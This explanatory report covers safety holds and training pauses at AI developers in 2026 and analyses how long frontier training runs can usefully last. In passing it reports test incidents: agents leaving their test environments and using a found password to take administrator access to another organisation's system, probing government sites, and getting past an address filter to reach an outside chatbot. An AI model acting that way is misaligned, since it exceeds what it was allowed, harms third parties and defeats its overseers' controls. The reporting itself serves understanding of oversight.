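OpenAI described spending about six months on safety and alignment work for GPT-4. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities, when testers had once had months. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work. In 2026 some companies added time again by withholding finished models from customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed some of their training. The longest of these delays was about four months, but most lasted a few weeks.

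### How far automated tests can shorten testing

A developer can save a lot of time by having a model attempt thousands of tasks at once and scoring the answers with software, but this helps only while stronger models still get higher scores. In August 2026, Anthropic assessed Model 2, one of the unreleased models that METR later studied, in a public risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic therefore has to write harder tests or rely more on expert judgement, and both take longer.

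Some automated tests are also slow. Anthropic's share-offering prospectus describes cybersecurity tests in which four models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A team with one week could run only four 34-hour sessions one after another. It could run others in parallel, but would have to wait for a result before changing the set-up in response.

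Those tests went wrong because a mistake made with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model kept working on an unsolvable task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. Anthropic then suspended some pre-release cybersecurity evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

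### The length of each hold and pause

A hold keeps a finished model from general release. A pause stops training or postpones its start.

| Event | Days | What it delayed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on Claude Mythos, February to June | 101–128 | release | company statement, end date inferred |
| GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's warning on August 7 to the first customers on September 3 | 27 | release and some development | documented |
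| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | 17–47 until the next Astra | release | reported |
| Meta's Muse model | unknown | release | company statement |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for deployment | 14 | training | documented |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, to August 28 | 10–39 | training | inferred |
| OpenAI's pause from about September 25 | at most 53, for at least part of it | training, testing and tool use | inferred |
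| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | several weeks | part of training | documented |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | at least 42 | start of training | documented |

### Finished models that waited

In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. The range in the table assumes that the hold ended on June 9, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.

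This hold could account for much of the interval between Claude 4 and Claude 5. If Anthropic had released Mythos in February as the first Claude 5 model, the interval would have been about nine months instead of 12.6. But Anthropic probably kept working on the model or its safeguards during the hold, so a February release might have been weaker.

The delay to GPT-6 Astra is harder to measure. OpenAI warned on August 7 that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework, and the model reached its first customers 27 days later. The actual delay could have been shorter or longer than that, because the date of the warning doesn't show when OpenAI would otherwise have launched. The staged release then made most paying customers wait only a few more days. However, OpenAI gave the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers, so everyone else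 was still waiting for them after the launch.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model's October release. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to a Reuters summary. An October release would have come 28 to 58 days after GPT-6 Astra, but the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came after 75 days. Of OpenAI's holds and pauses in 2026, this one had the clearest effect on the release interval.

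Meta has given less detail. In mid-September Zuckerberg mentioned that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He may have meant Muse Wonder, which Meta launched on October 12. Without the original launch date, the length of the delay can't be calculated.

Model 2 doesn't clearly count as a hold, because Anthropic said in its August report that it had no current plans to release the model. Anthropic later disclosed that it had stopped general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had also limited internal use of one frontier model until it could test the model further. Limiting internal use is more likely to slow the next generation than holding back a release,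 because researchers can still work with a finished model while its release is on hold.

### Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's summer pauses followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test. On August 18, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point and started on August 28. That hold lasted at least 10 days, and at most 39 if it began after the July 20 finding.

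Neither pause is visible in the release dates. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, exactly the average interval between OpenAI's numbered releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have planned to release it earlier, or the lost time may have affected models due later in the year.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and by September 25 had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

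The statement is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies to everything in the list, pretraining could have continued, because a model learning to predict text doesn't use tools. The press took it to mean that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. On either reading, the company stopped much of its reinforcement learning and some of its safety testing at the same time.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 53 days after September 25. OpenAI could hardly have tested and sold a model for professional work without letting it use tools, so at least part of the pause had ended by then, possibly weeks earlier. The launch doesn't show when OpenAI resumed training its other models.

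Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. For several weeks, the company stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks, but could still train in others. It released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 39 days after Opus 5, the same as the average gap between Claude launches from Opus 4 to Opus 5. Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Any delay from the pause is too small to see in the release dates.

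### Anthropic's postponed pretraining run

Anthropic first disclosed a larger delay in the prospectus it filed on October 26. Among the risks to investors, it listed a recent decision to delay pretraining its next base model "for more than a month" to better protect the model's weights, or parameters, from theft. According to the prospectus, the run hadn't started, although NDTV reported that Anthropic "paused training".

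Amodei (2026) gave more detail on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which argued for laws to slow frontier AI and listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. One was to move the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The prospectus and the essay probably describe the same run. The prospectus mentions only theft, while the essay adds that the company wants more time to improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions.

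Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to the Associated Press story carried by WPXI. If the delay is exactly six weeks, Anthropic had planned to start on November 20 or later. If it had planned to start on November 1 and now starts on January 31, the delay is 13 weeks.

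Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes some of the work that Anthropic is doing in the meantime:

- It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- It is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude is helping to write.
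- It is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments, and checking major changes to its training methods for safety before using them.

Some of this work has to be done before the training run. A company can't fully protect a model's weights from theft if it trains the model on an insecure cluster, and it can't easily replace pretraining data once the model has trained on it. Work on monitoring and misuse classifiers could continue during training.

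Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety and security. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. One hundred people are about 2% of the roughly 5,300 employees the company had at the end of September, but they come from the teams that build new models, where their absence could be much more noticeable. The loss of staff could also last longer than six weeks, since the earlier moves were indefinite.

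Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Rojas quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects this research to make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay". Better training methods could do this by reducing the compute the run needs. For example, if the run would have taken 90 days and research during a 42-day postponement cuts the compute by 15%, the run takes 76.5 days and pretraining ends 28.5 days late.

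Anthropic hasn't named the model or given a release date. If pretraining starts in January and takes 90 days, and the later stages take 38 days (the low estimate for Grok 3) to 98 days (the time they took for Muse Spark), the model would be ready between about May 9 and August 7, 2027. If Anthropic called it Claude 6, it would come 11 to 14 months after Fable 5. Claude 4 and Claude 5 were 12.6 months apart, so the next interval between generations might look normal despite the postponement.

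Amodei considers six weeks "substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the postponement would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a company can lose six weeks to its rivals on one model while its research continues almost as before.

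### Whether anyone can check the delay

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. The blog accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the prospectus commits Anthropic only to a delay of "more than a month" and doesn't include the November date.

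Anthropic had reasons to mention the delay in both the prospectus and the essay. A prospectus has to warn investors about anything that could hurt the business, and this one said pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind competitors. The essay presents the delay as evidence that Anthropic takes safety seriously. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. The postponement is at least a small exception, because Anthropic announced it without asking rivals to match it.

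Outside evaluators working inside the company with roughly an employee's access could settle the question by looking at the training schedule and confirming when the chips started work. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and wants the law to require them. According to thezvi, AI companies haven't fully delivered this access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Even a short public statement from an evaluator that the run was due in November would make the claim much stronger.

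### Government review

The US government has had a limited role in testing. A Reuters report carried by Dawn in June 2026 covered an executive order on voluntary government cybersecurity tests of models before public release. Under a voluntary scheme, the government can delay a launch only if the company agrees to wait.

Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if it found the risk to the public unacceptable. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, so some of the review would happen months before launch.

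A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress weeks earlier was much weaker than the essay's proposal. Tech Trenches, citing Politico, reports that only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and that it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would have made a government hold a rare emergency measure, while the essay's proposal would make government review a regular stage of development.

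The proposal sets no time limit for the tests, so its effect on release dates is hard to estimate. A 30-day review would add 30 days if the agency waited for the company to finish its own tests, and much less if both tested the same version at the same time. thezvi worries more that a testing requirement would change little unless a bad result had consequences, because the main developers already test their models and use outside testers. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of measuring these risks is still immature.

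### Waiting periods before a model can help build the next one

Amodei's proposed law would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it this way. Its staff can still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use.

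These rules restrict research, not sales. If developers cannot work on the next model without the new one, the whole waiting period is added to the development cycle. If they can continue with the older model, they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them.

Let *T* be the length of the cycle when researchers can use the new model from the first day, *w* the waiting period, and *s* how many times faster the new model makes the work compared with the old one. During the wait, the researchers complete work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model. The cycle then takes

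$$T' = w + \left(T - \frac{w}{s}\right) = T + w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

The table shows the result for cycles of 91 and 365 days, first if all work stops during the wait and then if the new model doubles the speed of work.

| Waiting period | 3-month cycle, work stops | 12-month cycle, work stops | 3-month cycle, *s* = 2 | 12-month cycle, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 105 days (+15%) | 379 days (+4%) | 98 days (+8%) | 372 days (+2%) |
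| 60 days | 151 days (+66%) | 425 days (+16%) | 121 days (+33%) | 395 days (+8%) |
| 90 days | 181 days (+99%) | 455 days (+25%) | 136 days (+49%) | 410 days (+12%) |

Even *s* = 2 is probably too high for most new models. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled over about a year in which the company released many models. If a new model speeds up the work by 20%, a 14-day wait adds about two days and a 90-day wait adds 15. The formula also treats the whole cycle as work that AI can speed up, but a pretraining run already under way takes just as long whichever model the researchers use.

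The waiting periods would matter much more if cycles became shorter or if AI did more of the research. With about a year between generations today, a 14-day wait would be hard to notice. But a 90-day wait could halve the number of generations per year if a company had a three-month cycle and depended completely on its newest model.

Lifland modelled the effect over several generations. If companies waited 60 to 90 days after every improvement from January 2027, this would delay AI able to do all AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

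In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days far too short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and the real delay could be shorter based on Lifland's smaller estimates.

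Enforcement would be difficult too. The proposed law covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company that improved its models in small steps might argue that no single step triggered the wait. Lifland's estimate assumes that the rule covers every step, an assumption he calls generous. Anthropic would also have to separate safety research from capabilities research, although better training methods can serve both. The essay suggests that an evaluator could make that judgement, but Tech Trenches points out that the essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of how Anthropic used the model.

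## Why training runs last months and not years

Pretraining took about three months for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, and about four for Grok 3. A developer could get eight times as much compute from the same chips by training for two years instead of three months. The main argument against this is that a rival could start later, train for less time with better chips and methods, and finish a better model on the same day.

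### The best time to start

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this argument into a formula. Suppose a developer has to finish a model *T* years from now. It buys its chips and settles its training methods on the day the run starts, and can't change either afterwards. Each year it waits, it can start with more effective compute, meaning the speed of its chips multiplied by how efficiently its methods use them. If this grows at a continuous rate *g*, a run of *d* years yields

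$$E(d) = d \times e^{g(T-d)}$$

in units of what today's chips and methods achieve in a year. The yield is largest where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{dE}{dd} = (1 - gd)\,e^{g(T-d)} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{1}{g}$$

The best training run length is the same whether the model is due in two years or five. If effective compute triples every year, *g* is ln 3, or 1.10, and the best length is about 11 months. If it grows tenfold every year, *g* is 2.30 and the best length is about 5 months. The table gives the yield for a model due in 24 months.

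| Length of run | Months of waiting first | Yield at threefold growth | Yield at tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 11 months | 13 | 3.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 months | 19 | 2.4 | 16.0 |
| 3 months | 21 | 1.7 | 14.1 |

At threefold growth, the 11-month run yields 50% more than the two-year run, but a five-month run still yields 79% of the maximum. The formula is therefore a strong reason not to train for several years, but a much weaker reason to prefer 11 months to five.

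### From 15 months to 9

The result depends on what improves while the developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues worked through several cases:

| What improves | Growth in effective compute a year | Longest run worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.3x | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 2.3x | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 3.7x | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets | 6.4x | 6.5 months |
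| All three, adding new chips during the run | | 10.2 months |

An older copy of *The longest training run* gives 2.5 months for the fourth case because of an error that Epoch AI corrected in 2023.

These are upper limits. A developer that can't predict next year's chips or budget has reason to avoid a long commitment, and bugs can force it to throw away a half-finished run.

Sevilla and colleagues were least sure how fast methods improve. They used a 44-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.7x a year, measured on image recognition. Epoch AI later put the figure at 3x a year, with a range of 2x to 6x, and the improvement in computing power per dollar at 1.35x. This lowered the limit for chips and methods from almost 15 months to about 9:

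$$\frac{1}{\ln 3 + \ln 1.35} \approx \frac{1}{1.40} \approx 0.71\ \text{years} \approx 8.6\ \text{months}$$

The range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Nearly all of the change comes from the new figure for methods.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the limit may have fallen further since. If methods improved at twice the old continuous rate, they would become nine times as efficient each year instead of three times, and the limit would be 4.8 months. But METR's estimate is based largely on test scores, which can rise for other reasons, so the 4.8-month figure is only rough.

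### Have runs been getting longer?

Epoch AI found that training runs for notable AI models, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing model, have lengthened by about 1.2x a year since 2010. Runs for frontier language models have lengthened faster, by 1.4x a year since 2020, based on 38 models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Epoch AI calculated that if this trend continued, runs would reach the limit of about nine months around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029.

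The largest runs in the same organisation's list don't follow a steady trend, however. Many of the figures are estimates.

| Model | Published | Training time in days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 32 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 |

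Run lengths grew sixfold in the three years to GPT-4 and then stopped growing. If they had since grown 1.4x a year, Grok 3 would have trained for about 180 days. The dates given earlier suggest it trained for 121 to 130 days, or up to 172 counting the weeks on a partly built cluster, so Epoch AI's figure of 90 days may be too low. Even so, run lengths would have to grow much faster than they have across these models to reach nine months in 2027.

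Developers publish too little to settle the question. Grok 3 is the only closed frontier language model of 2025 on the list, which has no run lengths for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5 and no entries after July 2025. Another analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, had estimates of both compute and training time for only 19 of 42 frontier models since 2020.

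Longer runs have been an important source of growth in training compute. Since 2018, training time for the largest models has grown by 1.53x a year, the number of chips by 1.69x and the speed of each chip by 1.41x, according to Epoch AI. Because these factors multiply, their shares come from their logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 1.53}{\ln 1.53 + \ln 1.69 + \ln 1.41} \approx 0.33$$

Epoch AI estimates that training compute would have grown by 3.2x a year since 2020, instead of 4.8x, if run length had stayed fixed. Longer training therefore accounts for about a third of the growth. At the slower rate, a tenfold increase takes 24 months instead of 18. A developer could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but larger clusters also take longer to plan and build.

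### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a student's post from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and the Harvard AI Safety Team, disputes the limits on run length proposed in “The Longest Training Run”. The student started with 746 training runs but could use only 95, mostly because the others had no recorded length. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded only the lowest limit, then 5.4 months, for the case in which chips, methods and budgets all improve.

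The student found little sign that developers were weighing better chips against longer runs:

- The average run used a GPU design that was 2.54 years old and gave about half as much computing power per dollar as the best available.
- In every year but one, longer runs didn't use chips that were worse value. The exception, 2016, had only four runs.
- Longer runs got far more compute per dollar, so many developers could have gained by training longer.

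People associated with EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, also said that progress in chips and methods was too unpredictable to plan around. The student was more than 95% confident that the theory didn't describe how developers had chosen run lengths, but found most of the limits plausible.

The last finding on the list is the weakest objection. The student charged each run the full price of its chips, so a run that lasted twice as long on the same chips got twice the compute per dollar. The theory predicts almost the same gain for short runs. At threefold growth, training for two weeks instead of one raises the yield by 96%. This is good evidence that developers weren't maximising compute per dollar, but it doesn't suggest that they should have trained for years.

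The finding about old chips is stronger, and it seems to hold for the largest models too. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on A100s, a 2020 design, and xAI trained Grok 3 in 2024 mainly on H100s, a 2022 design. New designs come out every year or two, so postponing a three-month run by a few weeks rarely gives a developer better chips. But chips matter much less than methods in the revised estimate. Leaving chips out raises the limit only from 8.6 months to 10.9.

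The theory fits a longer list of runs less well. OpenAI Five, a game-playing system from 2019, trained for 296 days, or 9.7 months. It was one of the largest runs of its time, and its length exceeds three of the limits above. DreamerV3, another game-playing system, took 272 days, but it is a poor test because it used so little compute that a single H100, working at the speed Meta reached with Llama 3.1 405B, could do the same number of operations in about a week. The longest language model run on the list, Falcon-180B, took 180 days, which is within all the current limits.

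Sevilla and colleagues argue that the limit will hold even if developers don't plan for it, because companies start runs at different times and those that come closest to the best length will produce the models with the most compute. But companies' budgets differ, and a larger budget can offset a small error in run length. At the revised rates, a three-month run gets 67% of the maximum yield, so a company with 50% more chips makes up the whole difference. A three-year run, however, gets only 17%.

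The theory therefore explains why there are no three-year runs much better than it explains why developers chose three months over eight. An Epoch AI researcher conceded something similar in a reply to the student, saying that developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and customers they lose by releasing it late. The researcher still expected about a year to be a practical upper limit.

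### What the formula leaves out

If a developer can add chips during a run as money comes in, it has less reason to wait for a larger budget. Epoch AI therefore left budgets out when it lowered the limit to about nine months. But a calculation added to the original article in May 2026 shows that budgets still matter when methods are improving. The developer chooses its methods at the start, so chips added later still use the old methods. The more chips it adds later, the more it loses by starting early.

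With the revised rates for chips and methods and the 2022 rate for budgets, the 2026 equation gives a limit of about 6.6 months. If budgets are still growing at the 2022 rate, a limit of nine months is too high even for a developer that can add chips during a run.

Being able to continue from an existing base model favors longer total training. Suppose a developer has trained a base model for three months and can either train it for three more or start again on the same chips. Continuing gives the model twice the total compute of a fresh run, so starting again is better only if methods have become at least twice as efficient since the first run began. If efficiency triples every year, that takes 7.6 months. Until then, continuing gives more effective compute, and the advantage lasts longer if the developer can apply some of the new methods to the old model. A network can therefore accumulate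 many months of training over several releases, even if no single run is unusually long.

The formula also assumes that the developer buys chips for one run and has no other use for them. As the spending figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai showed, final runs account for a minority of research computing, so the developer can use the chips for experiments before and after the run. What it mainly gives up for the run is then chip-hours for other work. Training on 300,000 chips for 45 days uses the same number of chip-hours as training on 150,000 chips for 90 days, and the shorter run can start later with better methods. Sevilla and colleagues accept that a developer renting a small part of a large fleet should wait as long as it can and then train briefly on many chips.

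Idle chips encourage longer training runs. If a new cluster has no other work, the developer loses little by starting a run at once and may as well continue it until it needs the chips for the next model.

Competitors make long runs less attractive. The lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index changed hands about every seven weeks, so at that rate it would change about five times during a nine-month run. A long run also makes it slower to copy a rival's new method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that even a company that understood the method immediately would need a new run of perhaps three months, while better-funded rivals kept advancing. If the run took nine months, the company would fall much further behind.

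### Why more chips can't shorten a run indefinitely

Doubling the number of chips halves the length of a training run only if the chips stay as busy as before. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models when this stops being possible.

Training proceeds in steps. In each one, the training software runs a batch of tokens through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the model's parameters. The next step can't begin until the adjustment is finished, and within a step the network's layers have to run in order. More chips can divide the work within a batch or a layer, but the steps still have to run one after another.

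A developer can reduce the number of steps by using larger batches, because more tokens give a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the parameters. Above a "critical batch size", however, enlarging the batch further uses more computation without reducing the number of steps much.

Dividing a fixed batch among more chips also makes each chip less efficient, because it gets a smaller piece of the calculation but still has to load data and exchange results with the others. An H100 can perform about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, so it needs to multiply tables of numbers with about 900 rows and columns to stay fully busy. With much smaller tables, it spends part of its time waiting for data.

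Even with unlimited chips, each operation takes some time to start and each message some time to arrive. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow nine microseconds for the two together, which sets a minimum length for the run:

$$t_{\min} = \frac{D}{b} \times 4\,L\,t_L$$

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, *b* the number of tokens in a batch, *L* the number of layers and *t_L* the nine-microsecond delay. The factor of four covers two multiplications per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion tokens, using the paper's assumptions of 4 million tokens per batch and 100 layers, the minimum is just under four hours. A real run would become very inefficient long before it got that short.

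Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a three-month run on H100s starts to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which they define as the point where utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, delays make a three-month run impossible however many chips the developer has.

The lower figure is 40 times the compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that figure in late 2027, 2.3 years after Grok 4's release. But a three-month run of that size would need about six million H100s at the speed per chip that Meta reached with Llama 3.1 405B. That is well above the capacity Epoch AI projects for the largest single site at the start of 2028, so developers may run short of chips before they reach the lower figure.

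In the paper's simplified formula, the compute at which efficiency falls grows with the square of the run's length. Halving the time therefore cuts the largest efficient run to a quarter. For a run the size of Grok 4:

$$3\ \text{months} \times \sqrt{\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{2 \times 10^{28}}} \approx 0.47\ \text{months} \approx 14\ \text{days}$$

Finishing that fast would take about a million H100s, roughly the capacity of Colossus 2 in mid-2026. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their compute figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a tenfold error would put the minimum anywhere from about 5 to 45 days. They also ignore hardware failures, which would make very large clusters less efficient. Still, three months is probably well above the minimum for a run of this size, and a developer with enough spare chips could shorten it considerably.

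Better hardware would help with larger runs, but faster chips alone aren't enough. The model gives a slightly lower threshold for the H100 than for the older A100, because computing speed increased more than network speed between the two. If all H100s were connected at the speed of chips within one server, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Cutting all delays to a tenth as well would raise it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

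Larger batches could make an even bigger difference. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at DeepSeek found that it grew roughly with the cube root, which would raise the threshold to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this optimistic, partly because DeepSeek used smaller models trained on more data than their calculation assumes.

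## Which stage set the release date

Pretraining was not clearly the longest stage for any of the models with known dates. Halving the pretraining run could have allowed several of them to be released six to nine weeks earlier. OpenAI could have saved more time in other stages of GPT-4's development, as could Meta with Muse Spark and probably Anthropic with Claude Mythos.

### The cases side by side

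The table gives the length of each stage in months. Preparation covers building the cluster, collecting data and testing the training method, three steps that developers rarely date separately. The last column shows which stage, if halved, would have brought the release forward most.

| Model | Preparation | Pretraining | Post-training and testing | Hold | Most time to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
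| GPT-4 | 13–15 (inferred) | 3.0–3.3 (reported) | 6.4–7.4 (documented) | unknown | preparation |
| Llama 3.1 405B | unknown | 2.6–2.9 (inferred) | at most 3.2 (inferred) | unknown | can't tell |
| Grok 3 | 4.3 (inferred) | 4.0–4.3 (reported) | 1.2–1.5 (reported) | unknown | construction or pretraining |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | unknown | 1.8 (inferred) | unknown | never released | none |
| Muse Spark | 4.0–5.0, including pretraining (reported) | included in preparation | 3.2 (reported) | unknown | rebuilding the team |
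| GPT-5.5 | unknown | unknown | 0.7–1.4 (inferred) | unknown | can't tell |
| Gemini 3 Pro | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | can't tell |
| Claude Mythos | unknown | unknown | unknown | 3.3–4.2 (inferred) | probably the hold |

OpenAI's stages for GPT-4 seem to have followed one another, so shortening any of them would have brought the release forward. Halving the training run would have saved about seven weeks, halving the work after it more than three months, and halving the preparation before it about seven months. The last figure assumes that OpenAI needed the whole preparation period to get its software and supercomputer ready.

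For Grok 3, halving either construction or pretraining would have saved about two months, so the two stages are too close to rank. For Llama 3.1 405B, halving the pretraining run would have saved about six weeks, and halving everything after it would have saved at most seven. Meta hasn't said how long preparation took, so it could have affected the release date more than either.

Shortening a stage doesn't always bring the release forward by the same amount. Meta might have used any time saved on Muse Spark's training run to improve the model, so the months spent rebuilding its team more clearly delayed the release. A faster training run for Behemoth would only have given Meta the same disappointing model sooner.

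Mythos is harder to judge. If Anthropic ended the hold when its safeguards were ready, finishing the model earlier would only have made the hold longer. If it had planned a hold of fixed length, finishing earlier would have brought the release forward.

Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirms that GPT-5.5 was the model codenamed Spud, so the figure in the GPT-5.5 row now depends only on Altman's forecast of "a few weeks". Halving such a short stage would have saved three weeks at most. Something earlier probably set the release date, but it could have been the training run, the data or a wait for chips.

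### Larger runs, new base models and releases

Jumps in training scale depend mainly on chips. At the recent growth rate of the largest sites, a tenfold increase takes about 23 months. Shortening the run makes the jump harder, because doing the same training in half the time takes twice as many chips. A company therefore has reason to train for longer if it wants a much larger model soon.

The length of a training run probably matters most for new base models. OpenAI's knowledge cutoffs show roughly how often it has trained on newer data. The first two dates below come from Willison's *GPT-5.2* (2025), and the GPT-5.5 date comes from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a list compiled largely from developers' documentation.

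| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Days since the previous cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | September 30, 2024 | |
| GPT-5.2 | August 31, 2025 | 335 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 1, 2025 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 | February 16, 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | 73 |

The last three gaps are close to the length of GPT-4's training run. OpenAI may now start each run soon after the previous one ends, but the dates would also fit if it refreshed its data every quarter and trained several models at once.

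A later data cutoff doesn't prove that a model has a better base model. GPT-5.2's cutoff was eleven months later than GPT-5's, yet OpenAI's base models had hardly improved at predicting text since GPT-4.

Cutoffs follow different patterns at other companies. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a cutoff of August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Google still listed a January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it released in May 2026.

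Ordinary releases depend even less on pretraining. A developer can post-train an existing base model again, distil it into a smaller one, or release a model it finished earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. If the pause also covered pretraining, OpenAI probably finished Astra's base model before the pause began in September.

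### Does the training run set the pace?

The best argument that the training run set the release date is that a developer can't sell a finished base model before the run ends, even with perfect data, plenty of staff and no safety concerns. In the cases above, the run took about two to four months. The developer can release a saved copy from partway through, but that copy has had less training.

A large run also takes chips away from other research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster" with ten times the compute. If that relation holds for smaller changes, research speed grows with compute to the power of 0.7.

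Suppose a pretraining run uses half of the chips for three months. Research then continues at

$$0.5^{0.7} \approx 0.62$$

of its normal speed, so the company loses about 1.2 months of research in addition to waiting for the run. In a twelve-month cycle, that is a noticeable cost but still a small part of the year. The estimate rests on one researcher's guess, and the true relation could be quite different at other companies.

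The main argument against the claim that pretraining set the release date is that most of the time between generations was spent on other work. Pretraining took about a tenth of the interval before GPT-4, and a fifth to a quarter of the year between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 405B. Grok 3 is the exception, because its pretraining run took roughly two-thirds of the six months after Grok 2.

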